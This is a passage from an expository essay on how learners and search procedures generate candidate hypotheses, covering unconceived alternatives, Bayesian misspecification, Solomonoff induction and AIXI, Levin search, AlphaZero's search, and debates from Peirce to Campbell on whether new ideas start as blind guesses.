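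Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, changes the rule of inference instead. Under the new rule, people must have certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations before they infer anything, so the inference comes fairly late in an inquiry. This is good advice for the inspector, who should have thought about faulty strips before blaming the kitchen. But the true explanation may be hard to come up with, and her confidence that she has covered the easy ones depends on how good she is at producing them.

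### Unconceived alternatives

Van Fraassen's argument points to a premise that nobody has supported. Kyle Stanford, in a 2006 book, used the history of science to argue that the premise is often false. His argument has four steps:

1. Scientists have often accepted a theory by eliminating the rivals they could think of.
2. In many of these cases there were serious rivals that nobody had thought of, although the evidence of the time supported them about as well. Later scientists thought of them and accepted them.
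3. Scientists today are no better placed to think of every serious rival.
4. So there are probably serious rivals to many of today's theories that nobody has thought of, and elimination is a poor reason to believe those theories.

Stanford attributes the failures to human faculties, which he describes as "not well-suited to exhausting" the serious possibilities (quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*). In *What you don't know can't hurt you*, Chakravartty (2007) says Stanford's argument combines two older ones: that evidence never settles which theory is true, and that past theories turned out false, so present ones probably will too. Chakravartty calls what Stanford adds to them a red herring. Magnus (2009) disagrees, arguing that unconceived alternatives explain *why* science falls short when it does, which a list of discarded theories cannot do.

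The most serious weakness is in step 3. Individual scientists may have failed to think of a rival, but today's research communities are much larger, and many of their theories have survived decades of attempts to replace them. A long search that finds no rival is some evidence that there is none, and this evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find a rival if one existed. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a serious rival exists. Finding nothing lowers that to about 9% if the search had a 90% chance of finding an existing rival, but only to about 47% if it had a 10% chance.

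The dispute is about how wide a range of theories scientists can generate, and neither side has a good way to measure that. A defender of current science can reasonably claim that scientists have become better at generating theories. But some rival theories may need concepts that nobody has yet, and adding more scientists with the same training might not help much with those theories.

### More data, the same false hypotheses

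One might hope that enough data would expose a missing hypothesis. Suppose the inspector's strips work perfectly and the true infection rate is 10%, but she still considers only 1% and 20%. If 10 of her next 100 dishes are infected, the evidence favours 20% over 1% by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.20}{0.01}\right)^{10}\left(\frac{0.80}{0.99}\right)^{90} \approx 48{,}000.$$

Both hypotheses are false, and she is now almost certain of one of them. If she carries on, she will become even more certain and keep predicting twice as many infections as there are.

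This is how Bayesian learners behave in general when the truth lies outside their space. Take a finite set of hypotheses, all with priors above zero, and independent observations from a true distribution $p$. The learner's belief settles on the hypothesis $h$ that is closest to $p$, where distance means the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*

$$D(p \,\|\, h) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{h(x)}.$$

This happens because each observation $x$ adds $\ln\big(h_1(x)/h_2(x)\big)$ to the log odds of $h_1$ against $h_2$, and the average of that quantity is $D(p\,\|\,h_2) - D(p\,\|\,h_1)$. For the inspector, the divergence is 0.144 for the 1% hypothesis and 0.037 for the 20% one. Over 100 dishes, the difference adds up to about 10.8, the natural logarithm of 48,000. If the true rate were below about 6.6%, she would have settled on 1% instead. At the rate where the two hypotheses are equally close, her belief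 would keep swinging between them.

Being close in this sense can be good enough for prediction. If the loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what happened, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis in its space by at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is that hypothesis's prior. But being close can still lead to a wrong decision. If the law allowed infection rates of up to 15%, the inspector would close a restaurant that complied with it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term *realizability* for the assumption that the truth has nonzero prior probability. It notes that predictions can have bounded loss without realizability, but the existing proofs of optimal action need it.

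### Every computable hypothesis at once

The most ambitious remedy is to leave nothing out. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that a learner should begin with every hypothesis that a computer could use to produce data. Fix a universal computer $U$, which can run any program, and write the programs in bits. For a string of data $x$, Solomonoff's prior is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

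where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ and $x*$ means any output that begins with $x$. The sum counts only minimal programs, so adding useless bits to the end of a program does not create another one. Equivalently, $M(x)$ is the probability that $U$ prints something beginning with $x$ if coin flips decide each bit of its program.

To predict the next symbol $a$, the learner computes $M(xa)/M(x)$. Suppose the data so far are 1, 1, 1, 1 and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program prints 1 forever, and a 20-bit program prints four 1s followed by 0s. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-20}$, so the learner expects another 1 with odds of 1,024 to 1. The real sum has infinitely many terms but works the same way.

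The prior also covers processes that involve chance, because $M$ is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a weighted average of all computable probability distributions and some that a computer can only approximate. Let $\mu$ be the true process and $K(\mu)$ the length of the shortest program that computes it. At each step $t$, let

$$h_t = \sum_a \left(\sqrt{M(a \mid x_{<t})} - \sqrt{\mu(a \mid x_{<t})}\right)^2$$

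measure how far the learner's prediction is from the true probabilities, where $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$. Hutter gives the bound

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}[h_t] \le K(\mu)\ln 2,$$

apart from a constant. It holds because the average includes $\mu$ itself with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The learner can therefore never give the data less than about that fraction of the probability that $\mu$ gives them. Every bad prediction lowers the fraction, so there can only be so many.

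For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total error is at most about 693 however long the data continue, so the errors must approach zero. The learner does not need to know what kind of process it faces, and the observations need not be independent. Hutter also shows that no other computable prior can improve on the bound by more than a constant. The bound does not restrict when the errors occur, so it guarantees little about the next prediction.

 

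Hutter claims that this prior removes the problem of new theories, and for an ideal learner he is right. General relativity had a prior of $2^{-K}$ before Einstein was born, where $K$ is the length of its shortest program, so it needed no place in a catch-all. A theory tailored to known evidence has to contain that evidence, which makes it longer and lowers its prior. "All ravens are black" has a short program, so its prior is well above zero. Even if the true process is not computable, $M$ predicts about as well as any computable predictor, with a penalty that depends on the length of that predictor's program.

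### Dependence on the language

As with any code, the choice of $U$, which is in effect a programming language, affects which hypotheses count as short. But switching to another universal computer changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. This makes little difference for long sequences of data, though Hutter concedes that the predictions can be arbitrary when the data is shorter than the translator.

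The choice of $U$ matters much more for a learner that acts. Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that uses a universal prior over environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice of $U$ can make it perform very badly. For example, a machine might have two levers, the left giving a reward a tenth of the time and the right nine-tenths of the time. The chosen language might have a very short program for a different world, where the left lever works as usual but a single pull of the right one ends all rewards forever.

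An agent with this prior pulls the left lever. It sees exactly what it would see in the ordinary world, so the evidence never counts against the threat. In Leike and Hutter's construction, $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the threat. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the agent puts a weight of about 95% on the threatening world and expects at most 4.8% of the maximum reward if it tries the right lever. As long as it expects more than 5% from the left lever, it will never try the right one. The agent therefore never collects the data that would reveal the true environment, even though that environment is in its hypothesis space with a positive prior. Wason's students had a similar problem when they tried only triples that fitted their guess.

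Translating from the ordinary language into this one takes only five extra bits. That would add about 3.5 to the bound on a pure predictor's total error, because a predictor receives the next observation whatever it believes, whereas an agent's data depend on what it does.

Leike and Hutter regard such languages as unnatural, but they report that attempts to define a natural one have failed. They also consider adding extra exploration. One such agent's average shortfall from the best possible value eventually shrinks to zero whatever the language, but the agent has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

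The choice of $U$ also affects Legg and Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence, which is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Leike and Hutter prove that any computable way of acting, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of $U$.

### Worlds that contain the learner

A hypothesis space that contains every computable hypothesis can also lack the true one. AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments that a computer can calculate or approximate in a particular way, and AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers a world with two AIXI agents. Each is part of the other's environment, so the true environment is outside both agents' hypothesis spaces, and the guarantees that assume realizability no longer apply.

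*Embedded Agency* objects more generally that AIXI has to be much bigger than the world it learns about. Real learners are smaller than their worlds. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models this by treating the environment as a computation that simulates the agent as one of its parts, which leaves the agent no room for a complete model of its world.

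*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gives a mathematical solution for worlds with several equally powerful agents. It constructs a class of environments that includes Bayesian agents reasoning about that same class, so each agent gives the true environment some prior probability. The construction uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves use the device. No ordinary computer can fully implement one, so the solution is more useful for theory than for building a learner.

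### What inclusion leaves to search

Even when the world is simple enough to fit one of $M$'s hypotheses, no computer can calculate $M$ exactly. A computer can approximate $M$ from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that print the data. But there is no general way to tell how close the total is to $M$, because a program that hasn't printed the data yet may still print it later.

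The practical difficulty is just as great. For a process with a 100-bit description, the bound on total error is only about 69, but there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ programs of that length. A computer that tested $10^{18}$ of them a second would take about 40,000 years to test them all. Levin's search makes the search computable by dividing running time among programs, but it can still take a very long time.

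Including every computable hypothesis gives each one a prior before anyone has thought of it, so evidence can support it right away. But a learner with limited time still has to produce the program for a hypothesis before using it. The inspector could have given "the strips always turn positive" a fairly high prior from the start, because it is so simple, but she would still have blamed the kitchen until she thought of it.

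## How search procedures propose candidates

The simplest search procedure guesses a candidate, tests it, and guesses again if the test fails. Natural selection works roughly like this, and so do systems that sample many answers from a language model or make new programs by altering earlier ones.

Suppose each guess is right with probability $p$, whatever happened before. The searcher makes one guess, and with probability $1-p$ that guess is wrong and the search starts over. The expected number of guesses needed to get one right, $E$, therefore satisfies $E = 1 + (1-p)E$, which gives $E = 1/p$. The chance of at least one right guess in $k$ guesses is $1-(1-p)^k$, the same formula that describes the edge of the reachable set.

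If each test takes one second and each candidate has a one-in-a-million chance $p$ of being a solution, the search takes eleven and a half days on average. Raising $p$ to one in a thousand cuts that to 17 minutes. A 95% chance of success requires about 35 days in the first case and 50 minutes in the second. Making the test a thousand times faster would save just as much time, so improving the generator and speeding up the evaluator are equally useful only if the evaluator makes no mistakes.

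### When the test makes mistakes

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is right, and the test accepts every right candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of a million candidates, 100 are right and all of them pass, while 999,900 are wrong and 9,999 of those pass. About 99% of the accepted candidates are therefore wrong. A searcher who stops at the first acceptance will stop after about 99 guesses on average, almost always with a wrong answer. Allowing more guesses doesn't help, because the search ends long before it uses them.

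In general, the odds that an accepted candidate is right are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s}{f},$$

where $s$ is the proportion of right candidates that the test accepts and $f$ is the proportion of wrong ones. The generator sets the first fraction and the evaluator sets the second. With the same test throughout ($s = 1$ and $f = 0.01$), a better generator has this effect:

| Right candidates produced | Accepted candidates that are right |
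|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |

So a better generator makes the same evaluator's results more reliable. A second test with the same error rate would also raise the figure in the top row from 1% to 50%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests miss the same flaws, the second adds nothing.

The table applies only if wrong candidates stay as easy to spot as before, which may not be true with a better generator. Suppose the new generator raises $p$ from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, but its wrong candidates are so plausible that 10% of them pass instead of 1%. Then only 1% of accepted candidates are right, the same as before. An engineer who tunes a generator to pass a particular test runs this risk, because the tuning rewards any candidate that passes, whether it is right or wrong.

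### Checking and finding

Guessing and testing is attractive when testing is quick and we have no direct way to find the answer. For example, a salesman might want a round trip through 20 cities that is shorter than 3,000 kilometres. He can check a proposed route by adding up 20 distances, but there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ routes, and only a few of them may be short enough.

Complexity theory makes the comparison between finding and checking a solution exact by measuring how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. The class *P* contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class *NP* contains the yes/no problems where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Is there a route under 3,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because the route itself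 is the proof. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems that are not in P, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes were the same, whenever a solution could be checked in polynomial time, one could also be found in polynomial time, although finding it could still be much slower in practice.

These classes describe the hardest cases of a problem, and the cases people meet are often easier. Good route-planning programs try only a small fraction of the possible routes. Checking can also be hard. Nobody knows a quick way to confirm that a given route is the shortest, and a scientific theory may take decades to test.

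### No free lunch for search

The no-free-lunch theorem for search implies that no way of choosing candidates works well on every problem. If every way of assigning scores to candidates is equally likely, the scores found so far give no information about where to look next. The companion theorem for learning applies the same reasoning to a learner predicting unseen cases.

The theorem covers any finite set of candidates, any finite range of scores and any way of measuring success, as long as the searcher never tests the same candidate twice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, shows that when the goal is to find a low point in a landscape, a procedure that walks uphill does as well as one that walks downhill, averaged over all possible landscapes.

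As with the version for learning, critics object to the equal weights. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, points out that no uniform distribution exists over an infinite set such as the integers. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the result does not hold for functions of real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version of the theorem. If the problems in a finite set are equally likely, all procedures tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling a problem's scores among the candidates always produces a problem that is also in the set. Route problems fail this condition because two routes that share most of their roads have similar lengths, and a random shuffle would destroy that pattern, leaving a list of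 lengths that fits no map. Igel and Toussaint argue that other practical classes of problems are also unlikely to meet the condition.

None of this shows which procedures are better, a point Wolpert makes about search as well as learning. In his analysis, a procedure's performance is the sum of how well it does on each problem, weighted by how likely that problem is. A generator can be good only for some range of problems. Someone who replaces random guessing with a cleverer method is assuming that future problems will have the pattern the method exploits.

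### Levin's universal search

The mathematician Leonid Levin described a very general bet in 1973, namely that some short program can solve the problem fairly quickly. Levin search looks for such a program directly. It can't simply run one program after another, because some programs never stop and there is no general way to tell which. Instead it gives each program $q$ a share of the available time equal to its weight in Solomonoff's prior, $P(q) = 2^{-\ell(q)}$. No program in the code is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most 1. The search then goes as follows:

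1. Set a time limit $T$ of one step.
2. Run each program $q$ for at most $P(q) \times T$ steps, including the time needed to check its output. Skip any program whose share is less than one step.
3. Stop if a program has produced a solution that passes the check.
4. Otherwise double $T$ and return to step 2.

Suppose a 10-bit program solves the problem, and running and checking it takes 1,000 steps. Its share is $1/1{,}024$, so $T$ must be at least 1,024,000 for it to finish. The search finds it in the round where $T = 2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. That round takes at most $T$ steps, and all the earlier rounds together take less than $T$, so the total is at most about 2.1 million steps. A 20-bit program that solved the same problem in 10 steps would not finish until $T$ reached about 10.5 million, so the search finds the slower, shorter program first.

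The total cost is roughly

$$2^{\ell(q)} \times t(q),$$

where $t(q)$ is the program's running time. The factor $2^{\ell(q)}$ doesn't depend on the size of the problem. As *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) puts the result, Levin search is as fast as the fastest algorithm for the problem apart from this factor. That is remarkable for a method that knows nothing about the problem except how to check a solution. But for a 100-bit program the factor is about $10^{30}$, and Schmidhuber concedes that such methods may be no more than academic exercises. They also depend on cheap checking, as *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* stresses, because the search may have to check a huge number of outputs.

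Levin search gives each candidate program a share of running time based on its prior probability. It does not update these probabilities after solving a problem, so earlier solutions do not help it solve later ones.

### Reusing earlier solutions

Schmidhuber designed a version called the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), which stores each successful program. On the next task, it spends half of its time testing programs that begin with the latest successful one and the other half testing new programs, which can copy and edit stored ones. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that come after it, and so redirect the rest of the search.

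He tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. Nobody could find that solution by guessing sequences of moves. But a search among programs can find a solution, because a program of a few instructions can solve the puzzle for any number of disks. It moves all but the bottom disk out of the way, moves the bottom disk, and then moves the others back on top.

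When OOPS was given only the Hanoi puzzle, it could not get beyond three disks in a week on an ordinary computer of about 2002. Schmidhuber then had it start with 30 easier tasks, in which it had to write a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It found a general program for these within about 0.3 days. Within another two or three days it found a general Hanoi program, which solved the puzzle for up to 30 disks.

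The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probabilities of the instructions that made up the earlier program, but the Hanoi program does not use the earlier program as a part. Some of those instructions are useful for writing any program that calls itself. Schmidhuber estimates that raising their probabilities made the search about a thousand times faster, and that the search would otherwise have taken several years.

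The result is a clear case of experience improving a generator, although people supplied a lot of the improvement. Schmidhuber chose the easier tasks, and OOPS does not invent such tasks for itself when it has only a hard one. He also raised the starting probabilities of instructions that he expected to matter. He calculated that if he had kept only the seven instructions that the solution needed, OOPS could have solved the ten-disk puzzle in under an hour with no easier tasks at all. A good choice of language can therefore save more time than practice on related problems. (Making that choice in advance, of course, requires knowing a good deal about the answer.)

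### Proposals learned from search

OOPS changes its proposals one program at a time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program DeepMind built in 2017, uses the results of its own searches to train a neural network to make better proposals.

ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* puts the number of possible moves at about 250 a turn in Go and 35 in chess. Four turns allow about 3.9 billion sequences in Go and 1.5 million in chess. The rules determine every legal move, so the program always has candidates for its next move. The hard part is choosing which sequences to examine, and there is no quick way to check whether an early move is good. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist managed to write successful rules of thumb for Go by hand, so programs had to learn them.

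*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with two outputs. For a board position $s$, the *policy* output assigns a probability $P(s,a)$ to each move $a$, and the *value* output $v$ estimates the result of the game, from $-1$ for a loss to $+1$ for a win. The policy is a generator with an explicit proposal distribution, and the value output is part of the evaluator. AlphaGo, an earlier program, had a separate network for each output.

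Before each move, AlphaZero runs many short simulated games. At every position in a simulation it picks the move with the highest score under a rule that it took over from its predecessor AlphaGo Zero:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have already tried move $a$ from this position, $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions those simulations reached, and $c$ is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and that estimate updates $Q$ for every move that led there. The second term makes the search try moves with a high policy probability early. It shrinks as a move is tried more often, so the choice of move depends increasingly on $Q$.

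Suppose the policy gives an obvious move A a probability of 0.6 and an odd-looking move B a probability of 0.01. Take $c = 1$, ignore all other moves, and let an untried move start with $Q = 0$. If A keeps producing an average value of 0.1, the search tries nothing else for about 200 simulations. Then B's score passes A's, and the search tries B once. If the positions after B turn out to be worth 0.4, the search keeps returning to B. After 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero ran for each move in training, A has about 200 visits and B about 600. In competition AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, which here would be B.

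The same visit counts retrain the policy. They give search probabilities $\pi$ of about 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, whereas the policy had favoured A. When the game ends with result $z$, training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln P(s,a) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2.$$

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy towards the search probabilities, and the last keeps the weights small. In similar positions the network will now propose B much sooner, which leaves more simulations for looking further ahead. AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays only against itself, so its proposals are worthless at first. They improve because the search produces better move probabilities than the network does, and the network is trained to match them.

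In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, then a champion program. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. Silver and colleagues credit the network with focusing the search on the most promising lines. That is plausible, but counting positions exaggerates the difference in effort, since AlphaZero ran on specialised chips and did far more computation for each position. Stockfish also had its own generator, a set of hand-written rules for which moves to examine first and which to skip.

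The method needed little change between chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), though the team trained a separate network for each game. The method also relied on complete rules, an exact simulator and a definite result at the end of every game, and few problems outside games have all three.

### Move 37

The best-known example of a search choosing a very unlikely candidate comes from AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where almost all the commentators said no human would have played. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the engineers put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game.

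That estimate is about human players, but AlphaGo's policy probably also gave the move a similarly low probability, because AlphaGo had first learned to propose moves by predicting those of strong human players. If so, the search must have promoted the move because the positions that followed looked good.

Under the AlphaZero rule, a search can run many simulations before it tries an unlikely candidate. If B's probability were 0.0001 and A kept its value of 0.1, the search would first try B after about a million simulations. If A's value fell to 0, it would try B after about 6,000. AlphaGo used different settings, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a search tries unlikely candidates when its budget is large or when the obvious candidates turn out worse than expected.

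Lee said Move 37 convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. Whether or not it was creative, the move was on the list of legal moves from the start, and the generator ranked it low without excluding it. Under this rule, a policy that gave the move a probability of exactly zero would have permanently excluded it. AlphaZero helps to prevent such exclusions during training by adding random noise to the policy's probabilities for the next move. Move 37 is good evidence that search can make up for a poor ranking when the candidates are already listed, but it is much weaker evidence about problems where nobody can list them.

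### Constraints and gradients

Many search methods work without guessing whole solutions. The AI alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, complains that people equate search with "babble and prune", which means producing many complete candidates and discarding the bad ones. In his example, a busy person planning a trip to the grocery store sees that her free time is the tightest constraint, so she looks for a gap in her calendar instead of imagining dozens of complete trips and comparing them. There are plenty of shops, so she can pick one near wherever she will be. Then she remembers that she has to take the frozen food straight home, so she chooses a gap at the end of the day. Each constraint rules out a huge number of plans without her having to think of them.

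Route-finding algorithms exploit structure in a similar way. Suppose a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle passes through ten stages, with three possible towns at each stage and a road from every town to each town in the next stage. There are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, complete routes. The best route to a town at stage five must begin with the best route to one of the three towns at stage four. A planner that works out the best route to each town in turn therefore needs to consider each of the 87 roads only once.

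An algorithm called A* can do even better by estimating which towns are worth exploring first. It can get its estimates by *relaxing* the problem, which means ignoring some of the constraints and using the solution to the easier problem as a guide. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line is a rough but useful guide to which direction to try. johnswentworth values relaxation because it is a general way to produce rules of thumb, so a problem solver does not need a separate set for every kind of task.

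Gradient methods change a candidate in the direction that improves its score fastest. Calculus gives this direction if the candidate consists of adjustable numbers and its score changes smoothly with them. AlphaZero's training computes each new version of its network this way, from the slope of the error. With a million adjustable numbers, a small step in a random direction changes the score by roughly a thousandth as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, and half of the random steps make it worse. But the method needs a slope, and the Hanoi puzzle as Schmidhuber posed it had none because it gave no credit for partial progress. Even when there is a slope, following it may lead to a candidate that is better than its neighbours but far from the best.

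Leon Lang, commenting on johnswentworth's essay, objected that the solver still has to solve each smaller problem, which usually involves babbling. For example, a website may show a shopper only the stores that are open, but a computer has already searched a database and rejected the closed ones. johnswentworth replied that guessing works fine for small problems and becomes impractical only when a problem has many dimensions, so most of the work is breaking a big problem into small ones.

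A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits shows that both have a point. A thief who guesses whole combinations needs ten billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, he can guess one dial at a time and needs about ten attempts per dial, or 100 in total. He is still guessing and testing, as Lang says, but he needs 100 million times fewer attempts because the clicks let him test part of a solution separately. If the lock only opened or stayed shut, dividing up the problem wouldn't help him.

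Lang's claim is too strong if it means that every method guesses somewhere. Someone can solve $3x + 5 = 20$ by subtracting 5 and dividing by 3, without rejecting any candidates. Similarly, a formula gives the least-squares line for a set of data directly. Oliver Sourbut, another commenter, doesn't count such a calculation as search. He thinks the search happens earlier, when the solver recognises the type of problem, thinks of the formula and judges whether it will work. An expert's first proposal may be right.

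A solver also needs proposals for how to break up an unfamiliar problem. Lang doubts that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because a solver must already see the problem in suitable terms before dropping any part of it. With ten constraints there are 1,024 choices of which to keep, and most of them may give no useful guidance. johnswentworth partly answers this by arguing that the same few constraints, such as time and money, are tight across many of a person's tasks, so a choice of constraints that worked for the shopping will probably work for a dentist's appointment. In a new kind of problem, where the solver doesn't know which constraints are tight, it has to find and test ways of dividing the problem up, just as it does other candidates.

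## Whether new ideas begin as blind guesses

Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about how people come up with the proposals from which a search starts. Some hold that anything truly new begins as a blind guess, one whose success nobody could have foreseen. Others reply that people's guesses are much too good to be blind. The two sides often mean different things by "blind", which makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

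### Discovery and justification

In 1840 the philosopher William Whewell wrote that every discovery begins with a "happy thought" and no rules can produce one. But he didn't think these thoughts were wild guesses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, he compared the event that prompts one to a spark that fires a gun "already loaded and pointed".

Later philosophers drew a sharper line between having an idea and testing it. Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms *context of discovery* and *context of justification* in 1938. Aufrecht (2010) explains in *Values in Science* that Reichenbach wanted to distinguish how theories actually develop from a rational reconstruction of them. Most philosophers now use the terms for conceiving a theory and assessing it. Karl Popper had already made a similar distinction in 1934. He held that psychologists might want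 to know how an idea occurs to someone, but that logic deals only with testing it afterwards.

Popper makes two claims. The first is that the origin of a hypothesis has no bearing on whether it is true. Friedrich Kekulé later said that his theory that the benzene molecule is a ring came to him in a daydream, but this didn't make the theory any weaker. The second claim is that discovery has no logic, which doesn't follow from the first. Even if no method guarantees good ideas, some methods may be better than others. Myers, in *Imagination and Hypothesis Generation*, gives the example of a loud thump outside an apartment door. Most people would think of a slammed door, a clumsy delivery or a neighbour's cat, but not an elephant. Myers argues that it is irrational to come up with explanations that contradict one's evidence, so there are standards for generating hypotheses as well as for believing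 them.

The first claim also has a limit. Tests make mistakes, so a hypothesis from a source with a poor record needs a stricter test.

### Peirce's abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that discovery did have a logic. He named it *abduction* and described it as "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives its form, which is roughly:

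1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would not be surprising.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Suppose a student in Wason's 2-4-6 task believes the rule is that the numbers go up in twos. She tries 1, 4, 9 and is surprised to hear "yes". If the rule were "increasing order", the "yes" would not be surprising, so she has reason to suspect that this is the rule. But she can reason this way only if "increasing order" has already occurred to her. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that such an inference can't introduce a new idea, because the idea is already in its second premise.

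Frankfurt also rejected the reading of abduction as a filter that decides which of a person's ideas deserve a test. Infinitely many hypotheses could account for any given fact, he argued, and a filter that lets them all through is useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a hypothesis might have to explain the fact satisfactorily, not just imply it, and perhaps only a handful would do so. That is a fair defence of abduction as a filter, but a filter is part of the evaluator, not the generator. Norwood Hanson, who revived Peirce's idea in the 1950s, said that the inference leads to a type of hypothesis instead of a specific one, but this doesn't explain where the type comes from.

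Peirce had another argument that doesn't depend on this schema. In his 1903 lectures, he said a physicist could think of trillions of hypotheses about a new phenomenon, yet gets close to the right one within a dozen guesses. If there were a trillion equally likely hypotheses and only one were right, a dozen guesses would include it about once in 83 billion attempts. Peirce concluded that people have a natural insight into how the world works, which is often wrong but not overwhelmingly so.

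The argument shows that physicists don't pick at random from everything they could possibly say, but it probably overstates how well they guess. Successful guesses are easier to remember than failed ones, and Stanford's history of unconceived alternatives includes serious rival theories that whole generations of scientists missed. A good record of guessing also doesn't show that anyone knows in advance which guess is right. Peirce thought people guess well because the human mind developed under the same laws of nature it tries to guess. On that account, much of the insight comes from evolution.

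### Campbell's argument

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that all new knowledge depends on *blind variation and selective retention*. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A real gain in knowledge reaches something that nobody involved already knew.
2. Existing knowledge can guide a search only as far as that knowledge goes.
3. Beyond that point, people have to produce trials without knowing which will succeed.
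4. Only a test can then separate the successes from the failures, and something has to preserve the successes.
5. So every real gain in knowledge depends on blind variation and selective retention.

One objection is that good problem solvers don't guess blindly. The Logic Theorist, a 1950s theorem-proving program, used rules of thumb to avoid most of the possible proofs. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* gives Campbell's reply. If the program's selectivity was appropriate, he said, it was "already achieved wisdom", which doesn't explain how the program found anything new. If it was inappropriate, it ruled out places where a solution might have been. The rules of thumb shrink the area to search, and only the search within that area is blind.

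Jung (2014), in *Evolution, creativity, intelligence, and madness*, quotes Campbell as saying that, insofar as there is a genuine gain in knowledge, hits and misses do not differ because of "talent differences in the generation of the trials". If so, generating good candidates would hardly be a capacity at all, and the best strategy would be to make more trials. But limiting the claim to genuine gains in knowledge makes it much weaker, because Campbell can attribute an expert's better guesses to knowledge the expert already had. He also thought that people who know two cultures well consider a wider range of hypotheses, so he did think some people's trials are more varied than others'.

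This way of answering objections makes the argument hard to refute, because any guidance that works counts as old knowledge and whatever remains counts as blind. *Without Miracles*, a book that defends selection theories of knowledge, admits that the theory may be true by definition when stated this way, but points out that this wouldn't make it false. The argument still rules out a mind that can foresee the right answer, as well as the view, which Popper also attacked, that a passive observer simply receives correct theories from observation. But it explains very little about how people produce hypotheses.

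### What "blind" means

Campbell did not mean that ideas are random. Someone who tries the combinations of a lock in numerical order is doing nothing random, but has no idea which one will open it. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings that people often run together:

- *Random* variation makes every option equally likely.
- *Undirected* variation produces options without any influence from the factors that will decide which ones survive.
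- *Unjustified* variation produces options without anyone knowing in advance whether they will turn out to be worthwhile.

The differences show up when one process has some of these properties and lacks others:

| Process | Random | Undirected | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing lock combinations with fair dice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trying lock combinations in order | No | Yes | Yes |
| Genetic mutation | No | Yes | Yes |
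| Kekulé proposing the benzene ring | No | No | Yes |
| Solving a quadratic equation by the formula | No | No | No |

Biologists use "blind" to mean undirected. A mutation from gene version A to version B is directed if it happens more often than the reverse mutation *because* B makes the organism fitter. A difference in the two rates is not enough. Some parts of a genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light increases some mutation rates, but in neither case is a mutation more likely because it would help the organism.

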